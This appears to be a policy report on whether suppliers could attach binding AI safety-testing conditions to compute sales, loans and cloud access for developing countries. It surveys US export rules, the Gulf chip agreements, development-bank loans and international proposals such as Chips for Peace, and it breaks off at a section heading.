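# Can AI Safety Requirements Be Attached to Computing Power Supplied to Developing Countries?

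## What a compute deal is and what would make a safety condition binding

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, most of which are in the United States, China and a few other countries. A compute deal is any sale, loan, grant or cloud contract that gives a developing country access to compute. The supplier is the government, lender or company that provides the compute or the money for it, and the recipient is the government, institution or company that receives it.

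Development lenders have long made loans depend on what the borrower does, a practice called conditionality. A compute deal could similarly require someone to test AI models for dangerous abilities or limit what the models do. Whether such a requirement would remain binding after the chips arrive depends on who controls the machines and how the parties write the contract.

### Why AI needs special chips, and who has them

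A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training passes data through the network many times and adjusts the numbers until the output improves. Nearly all of this is simple arithmetic, and much of it can be done at once. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed for drawing images, does thousands at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Large-scale training now often takes thousands of AI chips in a single cluster.

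Chips also differ in what they can do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, sorts the chips that cloud companies offer into tiers. Nvidia's H100 can train a model, fine-tune it (adapt a finished model with further training) and run it. The A10 can fine-tune and run models, and the older T4 can only run them. A country can therefore host AI chips but still be unable to train a large model at home.

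Sastry and colleagues also explain why chips appeal to people who want to govern AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold. A big cluster also uses enough electricity to be noticed, and anyone with access to the records can measure how much computing took place. In addition, few companies make the chips. Nvidia had 92 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

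In 2025 the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu made a widely cited count of the countries that host AI chips. They examined nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and found 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, give 32 countries instead of 33.

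The count treats a region with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, because the method shows which chips are present but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. TIME pointed out that an earlier version of the count left out chips that governments own or that technology companies keep for themselves. The list is probably also out of date, since the big cloud companies opened regions in Mexico, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and Chile during 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P counted every kind of cloud region, so some of these may have no AI chips, but other countries may well have joined Brazil by now.

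The gap is wider when measured by quantity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67 percent of it in the United States. If companies follow their published plans, the ten largest national markets will hold 93 percent of capacity in 2030. Brookings puts Africa and Latin America together at 3 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* tracked 75 very large sites in August 2026, all in North America, Europe or Asia. The sites it listed in July made up only about 27 percent of deployed AI compute, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). Governments have not filled the gap either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia by 2025, against eight in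 Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa, and two in South Asia.

"Developing country" covers very different cases. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malaysia, India and Brazil receive most of the foreign data-centre investment in poorer economies. Microsoft alone announced $17.5 billion for India. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's commercial data-centre capacity, by the World Bank's figures, and their share of American cloud exports rounds to zero. The two groups would negotiate with very different outside options, meaning the best deal each could get from someone else. Suppliers are competing to build in India, while a small country with an unreliable grid may have one offer or none.

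Few of these countries could pay for large-scale compute on their own. The World Bank gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a large AI data centre can cost billions. Cheap electricity is only a limited help. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between them, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that high public debt leaves many governments little room for such spending. A government that wants compute on any scale will usually need a foreign supplier to sell or rent it, or a foreign lender to finance it.

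### Four forms of supply

The simplest deal is a sale, in which the recipient buys chips, installs them and decides what runs on them. After that, the seller has leverage only through what the buyer still needs, such as repairs, software and the next order. That leverage can be considerable, because AI hardware ages quickly and many developers depend on the software that comes with Nvidia's chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. Still, the seller cannot switch off chips it has handed over unless they contain remote controls, an idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

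A second form is a data centre that the recipient builds with a loan. The lender doesn't control the machines, but it holds a covenant, a promise in the loan contract that lets it demand repayment or stop paying out if the borrower breaks it. The borrower may not control the machines either. Aykut and colleagues describe the usual industry arrangement, in which a specialist developer finds the land, secures the power and puts up the building, and a cloud company then leases the space and installs its own hardware. A government that borrows for such a building could end up owning it but having no say over the chips inside.

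The host country, the funder, the operator and the hardware maker can all be different. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value, and 56 percent by value among projects where reports mentioned AI. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of projects and 5 percent by value, which is probably an underestimate. These numbers are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. The paper's legal point is firmer than its numbers. A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad, so the operator's home government may have a claim on a data centre that the host country considers its own. Whether that claim amounts to control depends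 on the company's cooperation and the host government's response.

With cloud access, the recipient rents time on machines that someone else runs, often in another country. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes African companies and researchers relying on cloud regions in Europe or the United States because they lack local capacity. Cloud access gives the supplier more control than any other form of supply, since the provider meters each customer's use and can close an account. Locating servers abroad does not by itself give the supplier this control. Estonia keeps backup servers in Luxembourg in what the two countries call a data embassy, where Estonia owns the hardware and the site has the rights of a conventional embassy.

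The last type of deal is a free allocation, in which a government, company or donor gives researchers or start-ups a fixed amount of computing time. The World Bank's examples are domestic. South Korea has offered start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000, and several Chinese cities have promised between $140,000 and $280,000. A foreign donor could do the same. The donor would keep control of the machine and could turn down a researcher's next application. The amounts are small. At the $98 an hour that the World Bank quotes for an Amazon virtual machine with H100 hardware, the largest Korean voucher would buy about two weeks on one machine, far too little to train a leading model.

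### The five parts of a binding condition

A condition binds when someone has to do a definite thing and loses something by not doing it. In a contract that takes five parts: a stated duty, a party that owes it, evidence of compliance, a checker, and a consequence. An invented clause for a data-centre loan might run like this:

> The Borrower (*party*) shall ensure that no one publicly releases an AI model trained at the Data Centre without first testing it for the abilities listed in Annex A (*duty*). The Borrower shall send the Lender the test results and the record of computing time used in training (*evidence*). An independent Assessor shall repeat a sample of the tests (*checker*). If a model is released without the Assessor's written confirmation, the Lender may stop payments and demand repayment of the loan (*consequence*).

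Annex A might list the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Structured testing for such abilities is called evaluation.

The hardest part to get right is probably which party the clause binds. The borrower signs the loan, but the model's developer may be a tenant of the data centre who has signed nothing with the lender. So the clause obliges the borrower to "ensure" that testing happens, and the borrower would have to write the same duty into its contracts with tenants. If a foreign cloud company runs the building, the borrower may lack the power to insist on that. The clause includes the computing record because test results cover only the models that the borrower chooses to report. A record of computing time could show that a large training run took place and that no test results followed.

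By contrast, diplomatic texts often contain sentences like "The parties affirm their commitment to safe and trustworthy AI." Nobody could breach this sentence, because it does not require anyone to do anything in particular. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that the United States and Britain declined to endorse, according to Stanford HAI. Such declarations can influence later laws, and a government may find it embarrassing to ignore one, but a lender could not stop a payment because of one. Many real terms fall somewhere between the two examples, such as a clear duty with no one to check it.

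### Safety, security and timing

The invented clause is a safety condition because it obliges someone to test AI models or limit what they do, and a breach has a consequence. A security condition instead governs who may hold or use the chips and how the recipient protects them from theft or resale. It usually aims to prevent diversion, which occurs when chips, or access to them, pass to a buyer the supplier has barred. A contract might require the recipient to keep the chips in a named building, let inspectors count them and turn away customers from certain countries.

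Such a term can have all five parts and be binding without making any AI model safer. An approved tenant in a well-guarded building could still train a model, skip the tests and publish it. A tenant could also test its models carefully in a data centre whose chips are being smuggled out. Some measures help with both problems. Records of who used which machines, and for how long, would help an inspector find a barred customer and an assessor find an unreported training run.

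Enforcement also depends on when the recipient must meet a condition. A lender can require something before any money moves, for instance that the government set up an office able to evaluate models. This is fairly easy to enforce because the lender still has the money. But such a condition cannot cover a model that does not exist yet, and the government could cut the office's staff a year later. Conditions checked after delivery can cover the models themselves, but to enforce them the supplier has to take back what it has provided or cut off the rest.

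Paying in stages reduces the problem, because each year's money depends on compliance the year before. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that funders of publicly supported AI systems tie funding and renewal to periodic reports on outcomes, not only to an initial approval. How far a supplier can do this depends on the form of supply. After an outright sale with a single payment, the supplier can withhold little except future sales and support. A lender has leverage for as long as instalments remain or the borrower fears being made to repay early. A cloud provider could withhold service on any day of the contract.

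### The dispute

The question is whether suppliers could, and should, attach safety conditions with all five parts to the compute they provide to developing countries. Supporters think suppliers should use their control of a scarce input to require testing that might not otherwise happen. Some opponents expect recipients to buy from a rival that asks for less, so the supplier would lose both the sale and its influence. Others object on grounds of sovereignty. They think a foreign government, bank or company should not set AI rules for a country that had no part in writing them.

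## What current compute deals require

Suppliers' existing terms are some guide to what they could add. The United States publishes many of its terms in its export rules, an export-promotion programme and announcements of agreements with other governments. Development banks publish the standards their borrowers must meet, while Chinese state lenders usually keep their contracts confidential. The American terms on AI are almost all security conditions, and the banks' standards cover matters such as labour, land and pollution. None of the published terms requires anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, though a confidential agreement between Microsoft and an Emirati company may contain something close to such a requirement.

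### The American AI exports programme

In 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the full American AI stack, from chips to finished applications. *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the department's International Trade Administration, required applicants to form a consortium and offer a package with five layers: hardware or cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. Applicants did not need a buyer. American officials would list the approved packages and offer them to foreign governments and companies.

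Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the window closed (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Department of Commerce approved a first group of 33 packages in November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order now requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Approval brings help from American diplomats, faster handling of export licence applications and priority access to federal financing (U.S. Department of Commerce, *AI Consortia*). It does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

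The strictest entry tests concern ownership. An American company must lead each consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or be controlled by owners from one. Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of any company whose model is in the package. Foreign open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify, may be included if a qualifying American company deploys and supports them. Open-weight models from Chinese developers are ineligible regardless of who supports them. The department presumes that a package meets its hardware test if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is American. If the share turns out to be lower, officials may ask the consortium to adjust the package.

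As an exception, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country if the Commerce Secretary decides that this serves American interests. This could matter to larger developing countries. For example, an Indian developer's model could go into a package for India, but the developer could not use this exception to sell in Kenya.

Applicants also had to describe their privacy and security measures and the standards those measures would meet. The International Trade Administration gives two examples from NIST, the American standards agency: its Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of baseline security controls. Both are about protecting computer systems. The call for proposals does not mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers testing models.

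The call does not require anyone to evaluate any model, whether an American company sells it in a package or the buyer later trains or adapts it on the hardware. Because eligibility depends on who owns and supports a model, an American model could qualify without being tested for dangerous abilities, and thorough testing would not make a Chinese model eligible.

The department's National AI Center, which receives the export proposals, plans to work with the federal purchasing agency on evaluating AI for government use, according to *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026). These evaluations may focus more on whether a product suits an office's needs than on whether it has dangerous abilities. The call for proposals, however, offers foreign buyers no equivalent.

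The programme is also a weak enforcement tool. The call places duties only on the sellers, and it contains no penalty for a consortium that drops its promised security measures and no procedure for withdrawing approval. The promises would be binding only if they were repeated in an export licence, a federal loan or the buyer's own contract. The call does require every transaction to comply with export law and any licence conditions.

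Some packages would also leave the buyer with no chips to control. Salesforce, an American software company, is offering AI services that run on its own cloud, using its own and other companies' models. A government that chose this package would be renting a service, so Salesforce would be the natural party to test the models.

Applications were due to open on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. Safety conditions would be easier to write for a single deal than for a standing package, because officials would know the buyer and could ask what it intends to run.

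### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls carry penalties, which the promotion programme lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. American law allows fines for violations of up to twice the value of the transaction, and prison for deliberate violations. A new rule, which is 132 pages long according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It has two main parts that affect recipients.

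One part of the US export rules requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries as the reason. Singapore is rich, but the other four are developing economies.

Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore bring chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without one, whereas a Malaysian cloud company would need one. The exemption probably makes renting from American companies more attractive to Malaysian customers, and renting leaves the supplier in control of the machines.

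The other part of the rule deals with remote access. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent time on the same chip in another country. The new rule largely keeps that interpretation but controls what the chips are used for. Anyone who exports or transfers chips now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and Sudan.

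A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

> 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers a rough check, since it puts the H200's score below 21,000 units. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough. At the World Bank's price for Blackwell chips, they would cost $10 million to $13 million.

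The limit is low for a large data centre but high for most users in poor countries. If 760 H100s ran for three months at 40 percent of their top speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is enough to train a capable model, but it is about a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold for controlling model exports in an earlier American rule, described below. A start-up in Sudan is in the same legal category as a large Chinese technology company but is very unlikely to need this much compute.

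Data-centre companies cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because sites that share work as a single system count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and starts serving a large Chinese client two years later, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale. A safety condition would also have to apply to later changes of use to cover customers who arrive long after the chips.

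Companies do much of the checking. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers, and BIS enforces the rule. Data centres that already served large customers from the embargoed countries have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers.

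BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from their countries or tighten their access to chips. It could bar particular foreign companies from receiving American technology as well. These threats are much stronger than anything in the exports programme, and they can apply to governments that never signed a contract with an American supplier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to close a way around existing controls on physical shipments. The reason given in the rule itself is closer to AI safety: advanced models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, which are abilities an evaluation would also look for. But BIS tries to reduce the danger by keeping compute away from certain companies,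 and its summary of the rule includes no duty to test models that anyone else trains. BIS could still write a testing requirement into an individual licence. Licences are usually confidential, so some may already contain terms that go beyond the published rule.

### The Diffusion Rule and its quotas

The November rule also formally removed an earlier, more ambitious scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights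 (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

Most developing countries would have had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips each, according to a White House fact sheet from January 2025. A government could have doubled its quota by signing an arrangement to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Small orders would not have counted towards the quota. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit as 26,900,000 units of processing performance per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s. A university in a poor country could probably have bought all the chips it could afford without its government signing an arrangement.

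Data-centre companies could also apply for approved status. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, an official notice to exporters, an approved global operator could build in most countries under a single authorisation if it followed BIS's guidelines and stayed within limits on how much of its compute went to each region. An operator approved for a particular country could import far more than the ordinary quota. Approval depended on continued compliance, so an operator that neglected its security risked losing the right to obtain more chips.

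This was the closest any American instrument came to exchanging compute for promises about conduct. A trade-law briefing, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes it as giving access to those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But most of the concrete terms were about security. The control on weights would have made it harder for a rival to obtain an advanced model by requiring a licence to export it, but would not have required anyone to test the model. The larger quota likewise depended on a government's export controls and security policies, and the fact sheet does not mention a national evaluation office or tests on locally trained models.

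The Diffusion Rule is useful as a design, but it provides no evidence about whether recipients would accept such an exchange or comply with it, because no government had to choose between a smaller quota and a security arrangement. BIS announced in May 2025, just before most of the duties were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule then removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model weights.

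### The Gulf agreements

The United States has since negotiated chip supplies country by country, and its largest announced agreements are with rich Gulf states. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, provided they meet security and reporting requirements.

A larger agreement followed a year later. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate there. The total is six times the quota an ordinary country would have had under the Diffusion Rule, and the chips will probably be more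 powerful.

The announcement lists requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not specify a penalty for a breach or mention testing models. Because the chips will arrive over about two years, the United States could presumably hold back later shipments if Qatar broke the terms. Two-thirds of the chips will also stay under the control of American operators, which are directly subject to American law.

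The agreement between Microsoft and G42 has the most detailed publicly reported terms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed what they called a binding assurance agreement, worked out with the American and Emirati governments. According to the New York Times, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Reuters reported the following month that the agreement included customer checks intended to stop Chinese companies from using the technology to train models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London without relying on the Emirati courts.

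This agreement seems to have nearly all the parts of a binding condition on security. G42 owes specific duties to a partner that has a seat on its board and a way to collect penalties abroad. The agreement is harder to judge on model safety because its text is confidential. The companies said it covered the "responsible" development and use of AI as well as its security. It might require particular tests, or it might only commit G42 to good practice in general terms.

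Even if the G42 agreement does require tests, it would be an uncertain guide for poorer countries. G42 had rich backers and wanted a long partnership with a single American company, which gave it strong reasons to accept close supervision. Qatar's chip agreement follows an economic partnership with the United States worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in America. A low-income country could not offer anything comparable. It might accept stricter terms because it has no other offer, or suppliers might decide that the sale is too small to justify inspections.

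The two companies have also tried to work in a poorer country, announcing a $1 billion plan for Kenya in May 2024 that included a geothermal-powered data centre. A project like this could in principle extend G42's obligations to a developing country. G42 would have to comply with them, and its Kenyan customers would be bound only through their contracts with G42.

### Data centres built with development loans

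Development lenders already finance data centres, although most are small and hold ordinary government or business data. The World Bank financed one that opened in 2021 in Lomé, the capital of Togo. Its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in several African countries. The American government's development lender, the DFC, has committed up to $300 million to another operator, Africa Data Centres.

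These loans come with detailed and enforceable duties. The IFC's eight Performance Standards, which date from 2012, require a client to assess and manage the environmental and social risks of its project. They cover working conditions, pollution, the safety of nearby communities, land acquisition, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. The DFC uses the same standards as a benchmark. The World Bank has a similar framework of ten standards for governments, and it writes the borrower's commitments into a plan that forms part of the loan agreement.

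For a data centre, such a plan might cover the diesel generators, the demand for cooling water and compensation for people who lose land. The borrower reports on its progress, and the lender's staff review the reports and visit the site. People who believe a project has harmed them can also complain to an accountability office. If a borrower breaks its commitments, the lender usually first tries to agree on a correction. It can then stop payments or, in serious cases, demand early repayment. The evidence is mixed on whether these safeguards change what borrowers do.

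None of the standards deals with AI models. The duty to assess risks to communities is arguably broad enough to include a dangerous model trained in the building, but lenders wrote that duty with physical projects in mind, and a borrower could reasonably object if a lender read model testing into it. A bank that wanted such tests would do better to add an explicit covenant, which it could enforce through its existing reporting system and penalties. However, its environmental specialists could not judge an evaluation of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

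Chinese lenders have financed comparable facilities. In 2019 Kenya agreed to have the Chinese technology company Huawei build a national data centre and related systems at Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. A low-interest Chinese loan was to cover the cost of about $173 million. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, also with a Chinese loan and Huawei's technology. The government said it would move its data there from foreign servers to strengthen its digital sovereignty.

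Low-interest loans from China's Export-Import Bank normally oblige the borrower to use a Chinese contractor and to buy a large share of the goods from China. These conditions protect Chinese exports and do not govern how the computers are used. Public accounts of Konza and Diamniadio mention no duty to test or limit AI models. The contracts could contain undisclosed terms, but a model-testing clause is unlikely because the parties agreed both projects before evaluations of general-purpose AI were common and designed the sites mainly for government data and online services.

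The older Western loans should also be read with caution. The lack of a testing clause in the loan for a 2021 data centre in Togo is weak evidence of whether a lender would refuse to include one in a large AI project now. The American documents from 2026 are better evidence of current priorities because they deal specifically with advanced AI and put security and ownership first.

### The terms compared

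The table sets out the main terms. "Embargoed countries" are those under an American arms embargo, plus Macau.

| Deal or rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Who checks | What follows a breach | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exports programme, 2026 | Limits on ownership; a description of security measures | The American-led consortium | Commerce Department, when companies apply | No stated penalty | None |
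| US chip rule, 2026: five countries | A licence for advanced chips, except for American-owned companies | Exporters and anyone who transfers the chips | BIS | Penalties under export law | None in the rule's summary |
| US chip rule, 2026: remote access | A licence where a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 units to companies from embargoed countries | Exporters and data-centre companies | The companies themselves, then BIS | Penalties under export law; possible measures against the country | None in the rule's summary |
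| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (rescinded) | Licences, national quotas and security standards | Exporters and approved operators | BIS | Penalties or loss of approved status; never enforced | None among the main terms |
| Qatar agreement, 2026 | Physical and remote security; customer checks | Probably the data-centre operators | BIS | Not announced | None announced |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Security, customer checks and removal of Chinese equipment | G42 | Microsoft, at least | Financial penalties through arbitration | Possible, but the text is confidential |
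| World Bank, IFC and DFC loans | Environmental and social standards | The borrower | The lender's staff | Suspended payments or early repayment | None in the standards |
| Konza and Diamniadio loans | Normally a Chinese contractor and Chinese goods | The borrowing government | Probably the lender | Not public | None reported |

Ordinary cloud contracts are a partial exception to this pattern. The large providers' standard terms forbid some harmful uses, such as attacks on other computer systems, and a provider can suspend a customer who breaks them. These limits are binding and apply equally in Nairobi and New York. But a provider can usually enforce them only after it learns of the harm. They would not require a customer who trains a new model to find out what it can do before releasing it, and once the model's files are public, closing the customer's account would not remove them from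 circulation.

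## The case for making compute depend on safety

Since 2023 several researchers have worked out how suppliers could make compute conditional on the testing that current deals leave out. Most propose agreements between governments rather than clauses for individual contracts. But such an agreement could set the testing standard, appoint a body to check compliance and commit several suppliers to the same penalty. A lender or exporter could then refer to the agreement in an ordinary deal.

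Supporters of tying compute to safety argue that AI can cause harm across borders. A model trained in one country can help a criminal attack a hospital's computers in another, so each government has an interest in how the others regulate. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) add in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition between states could weaken everyone's rules, and that smaller or poorer states could not maintain a capable AI regulator on their own. Suppliers are able to set safety conditions because training a large model takes chips that few companies make. Supporters also see the exchange as fair because the recipient gets compute it might not otherwise afford, and the duty it accepts protects its own people as well as everyone else's.

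### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that the United States and its allies form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) developed or deployed on their territory. The members that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the global South. All members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models away from states outside the group. O'Keefe modelled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers.

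The commitments support each other. Regulation burdens members, and the shared benefits compensate them for it. Without the export controls, a country could decline to join, avoid the regulation and still buy the same chips.

The safety duty is narrow. Developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous abilities before release, and a model without such abilities would fall under ordinary national law. A Kenyan company that adapts a small model to advise farmers would probably have no duties under the agreement. Governments would identify the developers the duty does apply to by monitoring the companies that use the most compute.

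Under O'Keefe's proposal, a central organisation would publish standards and each government would write them into its own law, because O'Keefe does not think states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, members would review each other, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A government that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

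Poorer members could choose among subsidised use of leading models, help with adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help write the terms from the start. In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he says it would be unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, for the United States to impose its will without offering an incentive. He suggests local data centres for running models, which can be much smaller than those for training them.

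He also recognizes that the plan could fail if a recipient left the agreement and kept the chips or model files it had received. Benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient and still safe for the supplier if the recipient leaves. Cloud access meets that test far better than a shipment of chips, though it also makes the recipient more dependent.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. They borrow the idea partly from aviation, where American officials assess whether a foreign government can supervise its airlines rather than assessing each airline. A country would earn its certificate by adopting the international standards and showing that it can enforce them.

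Under this proposal, a government would issue separate licences for models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The two thresholds are fairly consistent, since 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. Data centres would have to account for their chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

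Under the invented loan clause, the developer is a tenant who has signed nothing with the lender, so the clause does not bind it. National law would bind it directly. A development bank could ask for the country's certificate before releasing any money, so its staff would not have to judge a cyberattack test themselves.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a requirement for certification, so that a government that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would then have to coordinate to avoid punishing a violator, whereas under most treaties they have to coordinate to punish one. However, the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

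The main attraction for a poor country is probably the monitoring service. The organisation would inspect companies for governments that asked it to, and those governments would keep the power to punish the companies. This would cost a government less than building its own agency of technical experts. The organisation would also help governments that fell short, as the UN's aviation body did after a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, when it brought in specialists from four other countries to train local staff. This organisation or a separate one would share safe AI technology.

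### Barring chips from uncertified states

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making access to advanced chips depend on meeting safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. How well nuclear supply conditions have worked is disputed.

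The importing government would have to have working AI rules and keep a record of where its advanced chips are. Its developers would have to report very large training runs, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share their test results. Belfield sets the threshold for these runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the one Trager and colleagues suggest. Few developers in poorer countries would come near Belfield's threshold, so governments would do most of the work.

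Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres itself and might eventually inspect them, whereas Trager and colleagues leave oversight of companies to national regulators unless a government asks for help. Belfield expects progress to take years or decades. Chip makers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only after these steps.

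The agency would also spread access to AI through training, shared computing infrastructure and projects for the public good. Belfield concedes that the plan would encourage smuggling and that importers might resent a division between states allowed advanced chips and states denied them. He answers that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that his scheme would at least show an excluded country how to qualify.

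*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter bargain, led by the United States and China. It would ban all training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To encourage other countries to join, the agreement could offer them AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would get compute to run existing models, but nobody, including the suppliers, could train a new leading model.

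### Why suppliers would share

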